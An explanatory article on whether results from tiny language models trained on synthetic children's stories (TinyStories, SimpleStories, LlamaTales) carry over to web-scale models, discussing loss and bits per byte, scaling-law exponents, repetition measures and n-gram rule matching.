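# Whether Findings from Tiny Models Trained on Synthetic Stories Transfer to Web-Scale Language Models

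## What are story-trained models, and what would it mean for a finding to transfer?

A story-trained model is a small language model whose entire training text consists of simple, machine-written stories. The best-known corpus comes from Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li's *TinyStories* (2023), a Microsoft Research study of how small a model can be and still write coherent English. Models trained on TinyStories mostly have between one million and a few tens of millions of parameters, and one graphics processor can train any of them within 30 hours. Because these models are small and cheap, researchers use them to study questions that would be expensive or impossible to study on the models behind commercial AI systems.

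Those answers may not hold for the larger systems. A web-trained model is a language model of any size trained on broad text from the web. A web-scale model is a web-trained model with billions of parameters or more, trained on trillions of tokens. A finding about one kind of model transfers when it also holds, in a stated respect, for another kind.

More story corpora have appeared since 2023. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, released about two million stories each in English and Japanese, along with models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) covers 17 South Asian languages.

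### Tokens, layers and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "decorations" may become "decor" followed by "ations". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next in the training text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again.

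Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width, or hidden size. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give each token before it. A feed-forward network, made of units called neurons, then processes each position separately. Eldan and Li examined a story-trained model with one layer and 16 heads, and found that some heads always attend a fixed distance back. In another head, the words "the" and "a" attended to "banana", the object the characters in the story were looking for.

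The standard measure of how well a model predicts is its cross-entropy loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which includes experiments on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, gives as a natural starting point the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly, $\ln 2000 \approx 7.60$ nats (perplexity 2,000). Trained story models reach much lower losses. In Eldan and Li's runs, which used a larger vocabulary, 12-layer models reached 2.02 (perplexity 7.5) at width 64 and 1.18 (perplexity 3.3) at width 768. Because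 the loss is an average per token, two losses are comparable only if the models split text into tokens the same way.

### The TinyStories corpus and its claims

Eldan and Li asked why small models trained on web text write so poorly. GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small, with about 125 million parameters each, rarely produce more than a few words of consistent English, even after long training. English may be too complex for a model of that size, or the web may be too broad. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store facts from every discipline while it learns grammar, and those facts may take up capacity it needs for grammar. To test these explanations, they wanted a corpus that kept grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning but left out most of the web's breadth.

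OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories corpus in words that a typical three-year-old would understand. Repeated requests for a children's story yield very similar stories, even with a lot of randomness in the sampling. To add variety, each prompt included a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from a list of about 1,500 basic words, along with a random subset of plot features such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. One prompt specified "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with dialogue and a bad ending, and GPT-3.5 returned a story about a girl in an ancient house whose roof falls in on her decorations during a thunderstorm. The corpus is still quite repetitive, and it is also small. One tokenised copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *pa1 tinystories*, holds 2,119,719 training stories and about 467 million tokens.

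For grading, Eldan and Li wrote around 50 story openings by hand, many of which break off in the middle of a sentence. Each model completed every opening ten times. GPT-4 then marked the completions out of ten, as if a pupil had written them, and the marks were averaged. A selection of the averages:

| Model | Trained on | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256, 8 layers | stories | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
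| Width 768, 1 layer | stories | 7.35 | 7.25 | 6.00 |
| Width 768, 12 layers | stories | 8.30 | 9.20 | 7.00 |
| GPT-2 small (125M) | web | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | web | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | web | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

These marks support the paper's main claims, that a model with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with a single layer, can write fluent and consistent stories. The one-layer claim needs some qualification, because the one-layer model got none right on a separate set of short prompts that test whether a model keeps track of who has what and who is speaking.

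The most quoted comparison is between a story-trained model with 28 million parameters and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, about 54 times as many. In the prompt, Tom serves Jane soup and she makes a face. In the small model's continuation, the soup is bitter, Tom apologises and they settle on bread and cheese. In GPT-2 XL's, Tom scowls and tells Jane that her soup must be "fresh like your daughter". But the table of average marks goes only as far as GPT-2 large, so the claim about GPT-2 XL rests on individual completions like this one, and not all of them favour the small model. When the prompt was a child's question about what language people speak in France, GPT-2 XL answered French and the small model answered English. The prompts are also all openings of children's stories, which suits the story-trained model better than GPT-2 XL.

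### How far away a web-scale model is

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. It has about 24,000 times as many parameters as TinyStories-33M, one of the larger published story-trained models, and was trained on about 70,000 times as many tokens. Kimi (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for its K3 model. TinyStories-33M is also shallower and narrower, with 4 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a width of 768, while the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has 61 layers, 48 heads per layer and a width of 6,144.

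Conventions differ on whether a parameter count includes the embeddings, the table that holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the difference matters most for small models. Finke and colleagues recommend counting all parameters, and point out that TinyStories-33M has 68 million when the embeddings are included. With 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, the table alone holds 38.6 million numbers. Embeddings also affect the claim about models below 10 million parameters. At width 256, a table for 50,257 tokens would hold 12.9 million numbers, which exceeds the limit before any layers are counted. Eldan and Li kept only the 10,000 most common tokens, which reduces the table to 2.6 million. Embeddings matter much less in very large models. In *K2-Horizon* they make up under one per cent of the biggest model, although the model labelled "7B" has 9.0 billion parameters in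 total.

Despite these differences, story-trained and web-scale models learn the same basic task. *K2-Horizon* describes pre-training, the stage that uses most of the computing power, as next-token prediction on web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. This shared objective, together with the shared transformer design, is the main reason to expect any finding to transfer. About 10 trillion tokens of the *K2-Horizon* data are synthetic, so machine-written text is no longer unique to story-trained models. TinyStories is distinctive for its narrow range of content.

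Developers also train web-scale models further after pre-training, including with reinforcement learning on tasks such as search and tool use, whereas story-trained models normally stop at next-token prediction. A fair comparison therefore uses the web-scale model from before that further training.

### Size and data change together

Going from TinyStories-33M to a web-scale model changes the size of the model and the text it learned from, both at once. If a finding fails to carry over, the failure alone cannot show which change was responsible. Crossing the two gives four cells:

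| | Simple stories | Broad web text |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiny model** | Story-trained model, such as TinyStories-33M | Tiny web-trained model |
| **Large model** | Large model trained on stories | Web-scale model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

The two cells in each row differ only in training data, and the two in each column differ only in model size, so comparing them isolates the effect of that one factor. When people apply a TinyStories result to a commercial model, they compare along the diagonal, from a tiny model trained on stories to a large model trained on web text. Both factors change, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

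Eldan and Li's original question, whether small models fail because English is complex or because web text is broad, fits into the top row. Tiny models should fail on both stories and web text if complexity is the cause, but only on web text if breadth is. The closest match in their table is between GPT-2 small and a story-trained model with the same depth (12 layers) and width (768). The story-trained model scores 8.30 on grammar, against 5.40 for GPT-2 small, and 9.20 on consistency, against 4.32. This suggests that breadth is the cause, but not conclusively, because stories for three-year-olds also use simpler language than the web.

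*K2-Horizon* offers an unusually clean case for the right-hand column. Four of its models, ranging from 3.7 billion to about 36 billion parameters, were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus with the same recipe, though none of them is close to tiny.

The bottom-left cell is a large model trained only on toddlers' stories, which would be of no use as a product. But without it, there is no way to check whether size has a different effect on narrow text than on broad text.

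The table also combines two variables under "data", the kind of text and the amount, because web corpora are both broader and vastly bigger than TinyStories. Experimenters can vary the amount alone. *Practical Scaling Laws* crosses five sizes of story-trained model, from 344,000 to 28.8 million parameters, with six quantities of story text, from 10,000 to 500 million unique tokens. To isolate the kind of text, a tiny web-trained control should get about as many tokens as the story-trained model it is compared with.

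### What kind of finding?

People skip "in a stated respect" more often than any other part of the definition. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of one 135-million-parameter model, shows how to include it. The paper limits its findings to one architecture, one tokenizer and the data mixtures tested, and adds that a reinforcement-learning method that failed might still work on another model of the same size. How much a claim of transfer asserts also depends on the kind of finding, and Eldan and Li's paper contains an example of each kind.

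Numerical findings are the hardest to transfer. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a larger model for fewer steps or a smaller one for more. Earlier studies of larger models found that the best size grows as a power of the budget, with an exponent of about 0.7 in one study and 0.5 in another. Eldan and Li saw a similar curve for story-trained models, though they acknowledged having few data points. The shape of the curve may therefore transfer. Saying that the exponent also transfers is a stronger claim, and the studies of larger models disagreed on its value.

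For a ranking to transfer, only the order of the options has to stay the same, and the gaps between them can change. In two-layer story-trained models of width 768, going from 2 attention heads to 4 and then 8 lowered the loss from 1.38 to 1.34 and then 1.33. A developer would want to know whether more heads still lower the loss in a large model. Differences this small could easily reverse, and some developers do not trust rankings from small runs for important choices. The K2 Team chose its data mix by benchmark scores predicted for the full-scale run rather than by which mix did best in small experiments. It did use small runs to set learning rates, but it did so by fitting a rule across several sizes and extrapolating it.

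Other findings concern what is inside the model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something recognisable in the text, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. In a story-trained model with one million parameters, Eldan and Li found a neuron that responds when the protagonist first appears. The two neurons they inspected in GPT-2 XL had no apparent role. Two neurons are too few to settle anything, but the example shows that a feature can be real in a small model and still be hard to find in a larger one. Some researchers expect circuits to carry over only in part. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes highly intricate circuits as unlikely in models trained on TinyStories, but the corpus as suitable for simpler ones, such as the circuit that identifies which of two named people is receiving something.

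The order in which a model learns skills can transfer even if the timing of each one changes. Eldan and Li report that the grammar score levels off earlier in training than the scores for consistency and creativity. They also report a similar order across model sizes, where small models can write grammatically but only larger ones can keep a story consistent. Either finding could hold in web-trained models without the other.

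A research method can transfer to a larger model even when all the results it gives there are new. One such method is having GPT-4 grade stories as a teacher would. Finke and colleagues reused a version of it with a different grading model and different criteria, which is transfer from one story corpus to another. Finding out whether a method still works on a web-scale model requires testing it on one, with an independent way to tell when the method has failed.

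## How much more predictable is TinyStories than web text?

Researchers measure how predictable a corpus is by counting how often its text repeats, or by training models on it and testing how well they predict passages left out of training.

### Repeated phrases and sentence patterns

Finke and colleagues made SimpleStories partly because they found TinyStories formulaic, and they measured the repetition in both corpora. From a random tenth of each, they ranked every run of four words by the share of stories containing it. A stock phrase produces several overlapping runs, such as "once upon a time" and "upon a time there", so they discarded any run that shared more than two words with one ranked above it. These were the five most common phrases left in each corpus:

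| TinyStories | Share of stories | SimpleStories | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| once upon a time | 59.4% | took a deep breath | 7.5% |
| there was a little | 28.2% | the sun began to | 5.0% |
| a little girl named | 16.5% | from that day on | 4.3% |
| a time there was | 11.6% | felt a spark of | 3.7% |
| from that day on | 9.7% | felt a rush of | 3.5% |

SimpleStories avoids the fairy-tale opening by design, because its prompts specify the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. Its stories are also longer, averaging 225 words against 175 in TinyStories. Longer stories are more likely to contain any particular phrase, so the contrast would be a little sharper at equal lengths.

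*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, counted the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in TinyStories. Of the 2,118,438 stories, 1,426,581 begin with "Once" and 1,258,475 with "Once upon", which is followed by "a" in all but 909 cases. Predicting directly from these frequencies would give a loss of 0.40 nats on "Once", 0.13 on "upon" and less than 0.001 on "a". The stories begin with only 691 different tokens. Words that carry a story's content are much harder to predict. "Loved to" occurs 546,806 times, about once for every four stories, but "climb" follows it only 2,524 times, which would give a loss of 5.4 nats on "climb".

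Besides stock phrases, Finke and colleagues measured redundancy in the text as a whole. They compressed 1,000 stories each from TinyStories and SimpleStories. Compression programs typically store a repeated passage as a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so more repetitive text has a higher ratio of original to compressed size. TinyStories had the higher ratio. It also scored higher on self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between two stories, averaged over all pairs. They also measured n-gram diversity, which is the number of different n-word runs divided by the total number of runs. For example, "the cat saw the cat" contains four two-word runs, three of them different, so it scores 0.75. SimpleStories scored higher on this measure, particularly for long runs.

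Two stories can share a sentence pattern without sharing any words. To measure this, the same study labelled each word with its part of speech and found the hundred most frequent runs of six labels, known as templates. "A little girl named Lily", with its full stop, fits one of them: determiner, adjective, noun, participle, proper noun, full stop. Every TinyStories story contained at least one template, compared with 88.9% of SimpleStories stories. Templates occurred 0.026 times per word in TinyStories and 0.016 in SimpleStories, or about 4.6 and 3.6 times in a story of average length.

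The 100% figure is somewhat doubtful. The paper lists the "little girl named Lily" pattern alone as present in every TinyStories story, but the phrase "a little girl named" occurs in only 16.5% of them and "a little boy named" in 5.8%. A nearly identical pattern, "was a little boy named Mark", has a listed share of 29.9%. The overall rate may still be close to 100%, because a story needs only one of the hundred templates to count. The count per word is a better basis for comparison because it is not capped at 100%.

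Stories can use simple language without being as repetitive as TinyStories. When GPT-4o-mini graded 200 sets of four stories, it gave SimpleStories much higher marks than TinyStories for variety of style and content, with no significant difference in simplicity, though a standard readability formula puts SimpleStories about half a school grade higher.

All of these figures compare one machine-written story corpus with another. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) found that text from language models had lower entropy per word, a measure of how unpredictable each word is, than both the written and spoken human English in the Open American National Corpus. TinyStories may therefore be predictable partly because language models wrote it, and not only because it uses a toddler's vocabulary.

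### Converting loss into bits per byte

Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, and it reached a loss of about 1.11 nats per token on held-out stories. That is a perplexity of $e^{1.11} \approx 3.0$, roughly a choice among three equally likely tokens. Students in a Stanford course competed to train the best small model on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages. Stanford's *assignment1 basics leaderboard* (2025) lists a best loss of 3.08 nats, which is a perplexity of 21.7.

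The two models used different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so comparing them doesn't show that web text is seven times harder to predict. Suppose a model's total loss over a sentence is 12 nats. If the tokenizer cuts the sentence into six tokens, the loss per token is 2 nats and the perplexity is 7.4. If it cuts the sentence into four tokens, the loss per token is 3 nats and the perplexity is 20, although the model has predicted the sentence equally well. *Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizers, describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

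The usual remedy is to divide the total surprise by the number of bytes in the text, since that number is the same whichever tokenizer cuts it up. In plain English text, one byte is one character. With $L$ for the loss in nats per token, the conversion in *Byte Language Models* (2026) is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

Converting loss per token to bits per byte requires the average number of bytes per token. *ECE 405 Assignment 1*, which is student coursework, reports an average of 4.12 for a tokenizer built on TinyStories and 4.37 for one built on OpenWebText. At 4.12 bytes per token, the TinyStories loss of 1.11 is $1.11 / (0.693 \times 4.12) \approx 0.39$ bits per byte. This is approximate because the 1.11 comes from a different tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 32,678. Vocabulary size seems to matter little on such simple text. *10K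 vs 32K Tokenizers Yield Similar Bytes per Token*, a 2025 blog post by SDcodehub, reports similar averages for vocabularies of 10,000 and 32,000. An average between 3.8 and 4.4 bytes per token would give a result between 0.36 and 0.42 bits per byte.

In an OpenAI contest for very small models, thwu1 (2026, *Record*) reported that a ten-layer model reached 1.14 bits per byte on FineWeb, another web corpus.

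| Model | Text | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's 160M model | TinyStories | 1.11 | 3.0 | about 0.39 |
| Best entry in the Stanford class | OpenWebText | 3.08 | 21.7 | about 1.02 |
| thwu1's contest entry | FineWeb | not comparable | not comparable | 1.14 |

At these rates, a five-letter word with its space takes 2.3 bits in TinyStories, a choice among about five equally likely words. In OpenWebText it takes 6.1 bits, a choice among nearly 70.

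The web figures are 2.6 to 2.9 times the TinyStories figure. This probably overstates the difference between the texts, because the story-trained model is large for its corpus and was trained on it four times, while the contest entry stored its weights in five or six bits each. Bigger models also predict web text better. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages. Predictions kept improving as the preceding context grew to about 10,000 characters, without leveling off. A 175-word story is too short to contain connections over that distance.

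Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such a model's score is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens per byte but increases the logarithm, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000, and two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. A lower score also does not guarantee better grammar. Across models with the same layers and 85 different tokenizers, bits per byte had a correlation of only 0.02 with accuracy on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

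A cleaner comparison keeps the tokenizer fixed. Nguyen trained models of three sizes on TinyStories and on Wikipedia, with one tokenizer and a single pass over each corpus:

| Parameters | TinyStories loss | Perplexity | Wikipedia loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.43 | 4.2 | 2.63 | 13.9 |
| 420 million | 1.28 | 3.6 | 2.43 | 11.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.22 | 3.4 | 2.26 | 9.6 |

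The Wikipedia loss is 1.8 to 1.9 times the TinyStories loss at every size, even though the Wikipedia models had about nine times as much training text. The smallest story-trained model predicts stories better than the largest Wikipedia model predicts Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia model has almost nine times as many parameters. Part of the ratio comes from token length. With one tokenizer that Scheibner and colleagues examined, tokens averaged 4.0 characters in narrative text and 4.6 in Wikipedia. A similar difference here would reduce the ratio to about 1.6 per byte. Depending on the models and the text, web text therefore takes between 1.6 and 2.9 times as many bits per byte as TinyStories.

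### Does predictable text change how models scale?

The text may also affect how quickly the loss falls as models and corpora grow. Developers often summarise that relationship with a scaling law of the form

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. The larger the exponent $b$, the faster the last term shrinks as the corpus grows.

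Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, fitted this law to artificial languages. Pandey generated six corpora from random grammars of increasing complexity and trained models of 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens of each. To measure complexity, Pandey compressed samples with gzip and divided the compressed size by the original size, so here a high ratio means text that is hard to compress. From the easiest corpus to the hardest, the fitted exponent for data fell from 1.31 to 0.14, and the exponent for model size fell from 1.05 to 0.56. As text gets harder to compress, the best use of a fixed computing budget therefore shifts towards more data and a smaller model. The trend persisted when all the grammars had the same vocabulary size, and there was no significant trend among grammars with similar compressibility.

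If real text behaves the same way, the best model size for a given amount of compute will differ between TinyStories and the web. This evidence is weak, and weaker for the exponents than for the direction of the effect. Pandey fitted the law only to artificial text, and four of the five published fits have a negative $E$, which is impossible for a cross-entropy loss.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, worked with TinyStories itself, and with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They derived the exponent for data from two properties of a corpus. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context lengthens. If $H_n$ is that uncertainty given the previous $n$ tokens, and $H_\infty$ is the level it approaches, then

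$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them, which they describe as $n^{-\beta}$. In a corpus of $P$ tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of strength about $P^{-1/2}$. A real link stands out only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than that, which limits the usable context to a distance

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

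Suppose the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its remaining loss then comes from the context it cannot yet use, and putting $n^*$ into the first formula gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Uncertainty falls faster with context in TinyStories ($\gamma = 0.325$) than in WikiText (0.265), and the links fade at similar rates ($\beta = 0.88$ and 0.94). The predicted exponents are $0.185 \pm 0.013$ for TinyStories and $0.141 \pm 0.025$ for WikiText. At the central values, halving the loss above the floor would take about 40 times as much text for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText. The error bars make the WikiText figure very uncertain, but fits to the first eight points of each measured curve also gave different exponents, 0.173 to 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.147 to 0.161 for WikiText.

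In this case the same formula holds for both corpora, but the exponent differs. A developer who used the TinyStories exponent for Wikipedia would overestimate the benefit of extra data. Both this study and Pandey's found that models improve faster with extra data when the text is more predictable. The usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the formula holds for models with trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

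### Matching a model's predictions to n-gram rules

A low loss shows that a model predicts its text well, but not how it uses the context. Nguyen mainly studies how closely a model's predictions resemble simple counts from its training text.

Each rule takes the last few tokens of the context and does one of three things with each token. It keeps the token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that any single token can fill. The rule then looks up what is left in the training text and counts what comes next. If $C$ is the context and $S_\sigma(C)$ is what remains after applying a pattern $\sigma$ of keeps, drops and wildcards, the rule gives the next token $t$ the probability

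$$R_\sigma(t \mid C) = \frac{\text{number of times } S_\sigma(C) \text{ is followed by } t}{\text{number of times } S_\sigma(C) \text{ is followed by any token}}.$$

Take the context "the tired dog", and suppose that only three words can follow it. A rule that keeps "the" and "dog" has three options for "tired". With invented counts, they might look like this:

| Treatment of "tired" | Text to look up | Occurrences | "slept" | "barked" | "ran" |
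|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | "the tired dog" | 10 | 6 (0.60) | 1 (0.10) | 3 (0.30) |
| Drop | "the dog" | 1,000 | 50 (0.05) | 550 (0.55) | 400 (0.40) |
| Wildcard | "the", any one token, "dog" | 200 | 40 (0.20) | 100 (0.50) | 60 (0.30) |

Keeping "tired" gives a specific prediction based on very few examples. Dropping it gives many examples, but of dogs in general. The wildcard falls between the two, since it covers big dogs and brown dogs as well as tired ones.

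The next step is to find the rule closest to the model. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |p_t - q_t|,$$

which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Suppose the model gives "slept" 0.50, "barked" 0.20 and "ran" 0.30. Its distance is 0.10 from the keep rule, 0.30 from the wildcard rule and 0.45 from the drop rule. The keep rule is closest, and its most likely word, "slept", is also the model's, so this prediction counts as a match.

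The number of distinct rules grows quickly with context length. There are 2 rules for a single token (one of them ignores the context), and 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233 for contexts of up to two, three, four, five and six tokens. For seven tokens the paper gives 378, although the counting method behind the earlier numbers would give 610.

The main model had 160 million parameters in 12 layers and was trained for four passes over the 480 million tokens of TinyStories. A supporting experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for a single pass over 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The counts used in the rules came from the same text the models were trained on.

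### Short rules give way to longer ones

Nguyen tracked the distance between the 160M story-trained model and its closest rule throughout training. Early on, this distance fell for rules of every length. Later it rose for rules that use four tokens or fewer, but kept falling for those that use up to six or seven. The rules came from counts over the whole corpus and did not change during training, so the changes in distance came entirely from changes in the model.

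The closest rule also became better at predicting the actual next token. This continued even for rule sets whose distance from the model had stopped falling, which means the model was growing closer to the rules in the set that predicted better. The paper compares this progression to a curriculum that moves from easy material to harder material.

A 1.4-billion-parameter model that made ten passes over TinyStories began to overfit, with its loss still falling on the training stories but rising on held-out ones. When the model could see only the last few tokens, up to seven, its loss eventually rose on both sets of stories. It was probably memorising long passages at the expense of what it had learned about short contexts. This suggests that developers could decide when to stop training without setting any text aside, by regularly testing the model on short pieces of its training text and stopping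 when the loss on them starts to rise.

### A match chosen in hindsight

On 100 held-out stories (about 22,000 tokens), the closest rule with up to seven tokens of context had the same top prediction as the model 79% of the time. On ten held-out Wikipedia passages, it did so 68% of the time. Distance here is the largest gap in probability for any single token. Using $d$ instead gives 78% and 65%. The models' top predictions matched the actual next token less often, 69.6% of the time in the stories and 54.9% in Wikipedia.

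The procedure picks a rule based on the model's prediction, so these matches don't show that the models are mostly n-gram tables. Suppose a second model gives "slept" 0.25, "barked" 0.45 and "ran" 0.30 after "the tired dog". Its prediction is closest to the wildcard rule, at a distance of 0.05, and both have "barked" as the top word. The two models make different predictions, yet both count as matching a rule. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions and not an explanation, which would have to specify in advance which rule applies and why.

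The study includes a baseline that does choose in advance. Known as backoff, it takes the last seven tokens and shortens the context from the left until it finds a sequence that occurs in the training text. The table shows how often each approach agreed with the model's top prediction:

| Available rules | Choice of rule | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest context found in the training text | in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
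| Recent tokens, any length up to seven | closest to the model | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, with the option to drop tokens | closest to the model | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, with wildcards as well | closest to the model | 78.9% | 67.7% |

About 22 of the 79 percentage points on TinyStories, and 24 of the 68 on Wikipedia, come from having more rules and choosing among them in hindsight. The gap between the corpora is similar either way, at 13 points with backoff and 11 with the full set of rules.

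A large enough set of rules could always match the model's top prediction. It would only need one rule for each word in the vocabulary, predicting that word with certainty. Such rules would be far from the model's full set of probabilities, so the study also reports $d$, the average distance between the rules' probabilities and the model's. As the rules became richer, $d$ fell to 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. The larger sets therefore do describe the models better, but on average they still assign more than a quarter of the probability differently from the model.

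One experiment in the study comes closer to predicting when a rule will fit. Nguyen trained the same model five times on TinyStories, changing only the order of the text, and compared the predictions for about 6,000 seven-token contexts. No single rule could fit all five models when they disagreed, but when they agreed, a simple rule usually came close to their prediction, even if the context was rare in the training text. This pattern still does not identify which rule will fit, but it carried over almost unchanged to six-token contexts from Wikipedia, a more complex corpus.

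The 79% and 68% come from models of different sizes, but size barely affects how often a model matches a rule. After one pass over each corpus, models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters matched a rule 79.6%, 79.2% and 79.3% of the time on TinyStories, and 67.8%, 67.7% and 67.7% on Wikipedia. The 12-point gap therefore comes from the text. Matches are still frequent on Wikipedia, so they are not peculiar to children's stories. But none of these models is close to web scale, and Nguyen expects current large models to go well beyond rules about literal tokens, for example when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

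The higher match on TinyStories does not show that story-trained models depend more heavily on n-grams. After "Once upon", a model that had only memorised phrases would predict "a", and so would a model with a good command of English. Two such models will agree more often on more formulaic text, so a match with an n-gram rule is weaker evidence there of which model made the prediction.

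## Does fluent story writing show that a tiny model knows English?

Eldan and Li showed that models with a few million parameters can write fluent, consistent stories. The main objection to concluding that such small models can learn English is that the training data, TinyStories, is so narrow and regular that a model can write similar stories fluently without a general command of the language.

Suppose a model has learned a few thousand sentence patterns, the words that can fill the gaps in each, and the kinds of event that tend to follow one another in children's stories. It would write grammatical stories in which sad children cheer up and lost toys reappear. It could write a different story every time, so a search for copied passages would find nothing. It would also make few mistakes, because stories like those in the corpus seldom require anything it has not learned. In "the picture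 of the dogs is nice", for example, the verb has to agree with "picture", not the nearer noun "dogs". A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun could still write good stories if such sentences were rare.

Testing on ordinary story text cannot distinguish such a model from one that has learned English more generally, because both would behave alike on it. Matches with n-gram rules cannot distinguish them either, for the same reason. Useful tests use text on which the two models would behave differently, such as other genres or sentences built to check a single rule of grammar.

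### Adult vocabulary is as easy to learn

Researchers often credit the success of TinyStories to its childlike language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested this explanation in *Readability ≠ Learnability* by varying how hard the text is to read while keeping its format fixed.

They generated new corpora with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. LlamaTales-Jr follows the TinyStories recipe, using words a five-year-old would understand. LlamaTales-GRE keeps the same format but takes its required words from vocabulary for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and its prompt describes a writer whose readers have a college graduate's vocabulary. A typical LlamaTales-Jr story is about a rabbit named Benny who gets a video from a squirrel, while a typical LlamaTales-GRE story opens in "the mystical realm of Aethoria". Three more corpora use the adult vocabulary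 for history, sport and news, and three web corpora are included for comparison. Each corpus has about a billion tokens.

| | TinyStories | LlamaTales-Jr | LlamaTales-GRE | FineWeb (web text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grade needed to read it (Flesch–Kincaid) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| Coherence, out of 100 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 77.4 |
| Different two-token runs (millions) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 42.6 |
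| Different four-token runs (millions) | 88 | 110 | 161 | 574 |

On each of the four corpora in the table, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained six models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Each model was trained for ten passes over its corpus, a total of 10 billion tokens. It then continued 1,000 openings of 50 tokens from held-out text, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored the continuations for coherence from 1 to 100.

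The 33-million-parameter model trained on LlamaTales-GRE scored about as well on openings from that corpus as Llama-3.1-70B, which has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters. Models trained on LlamaTales-Jr did about equally well on openings from their own corpus. A small model therefore does not need a toddler's vocabulary to write coherently.

The models trained on adult-level stories also seemed to learn faster. They passed a score of 85 after one pass over the corpus, while models trained on either children's corpus started lower and improved over later passes. Part of this lead may come from the scoring, because the adult-level stories themselves score 94.4. A score of 85 is therefore 90% of the level in their training text, compared with 95% of the level in LlamaTales-Jr.

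### Low diversity as the explanation

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick argue that small models do well on these corpora because the text has low n-gram diversity. Web text is less coherent to begin with, so they compare each model with what it learned from:

$$\text{learnability ratio} = \frac{\text{coherence of the model's output}}{\text{coherence of its training text}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the model writes about as coherently as the text it was trained on. A model that scored 60 would have a ratio of $60/77.4 = 0.78$ if it was trained on FineWeb and $60/94.4 = 0.64$ if it was trained on LlamaTales-GRE. In the actual results, models trained on machine-written corpora had ratios close to 1, much higher than those of models trained on web corpora. LlamaTales-GRE and FineWeb are about equally hard to read, so reading level cannot explain the difference.

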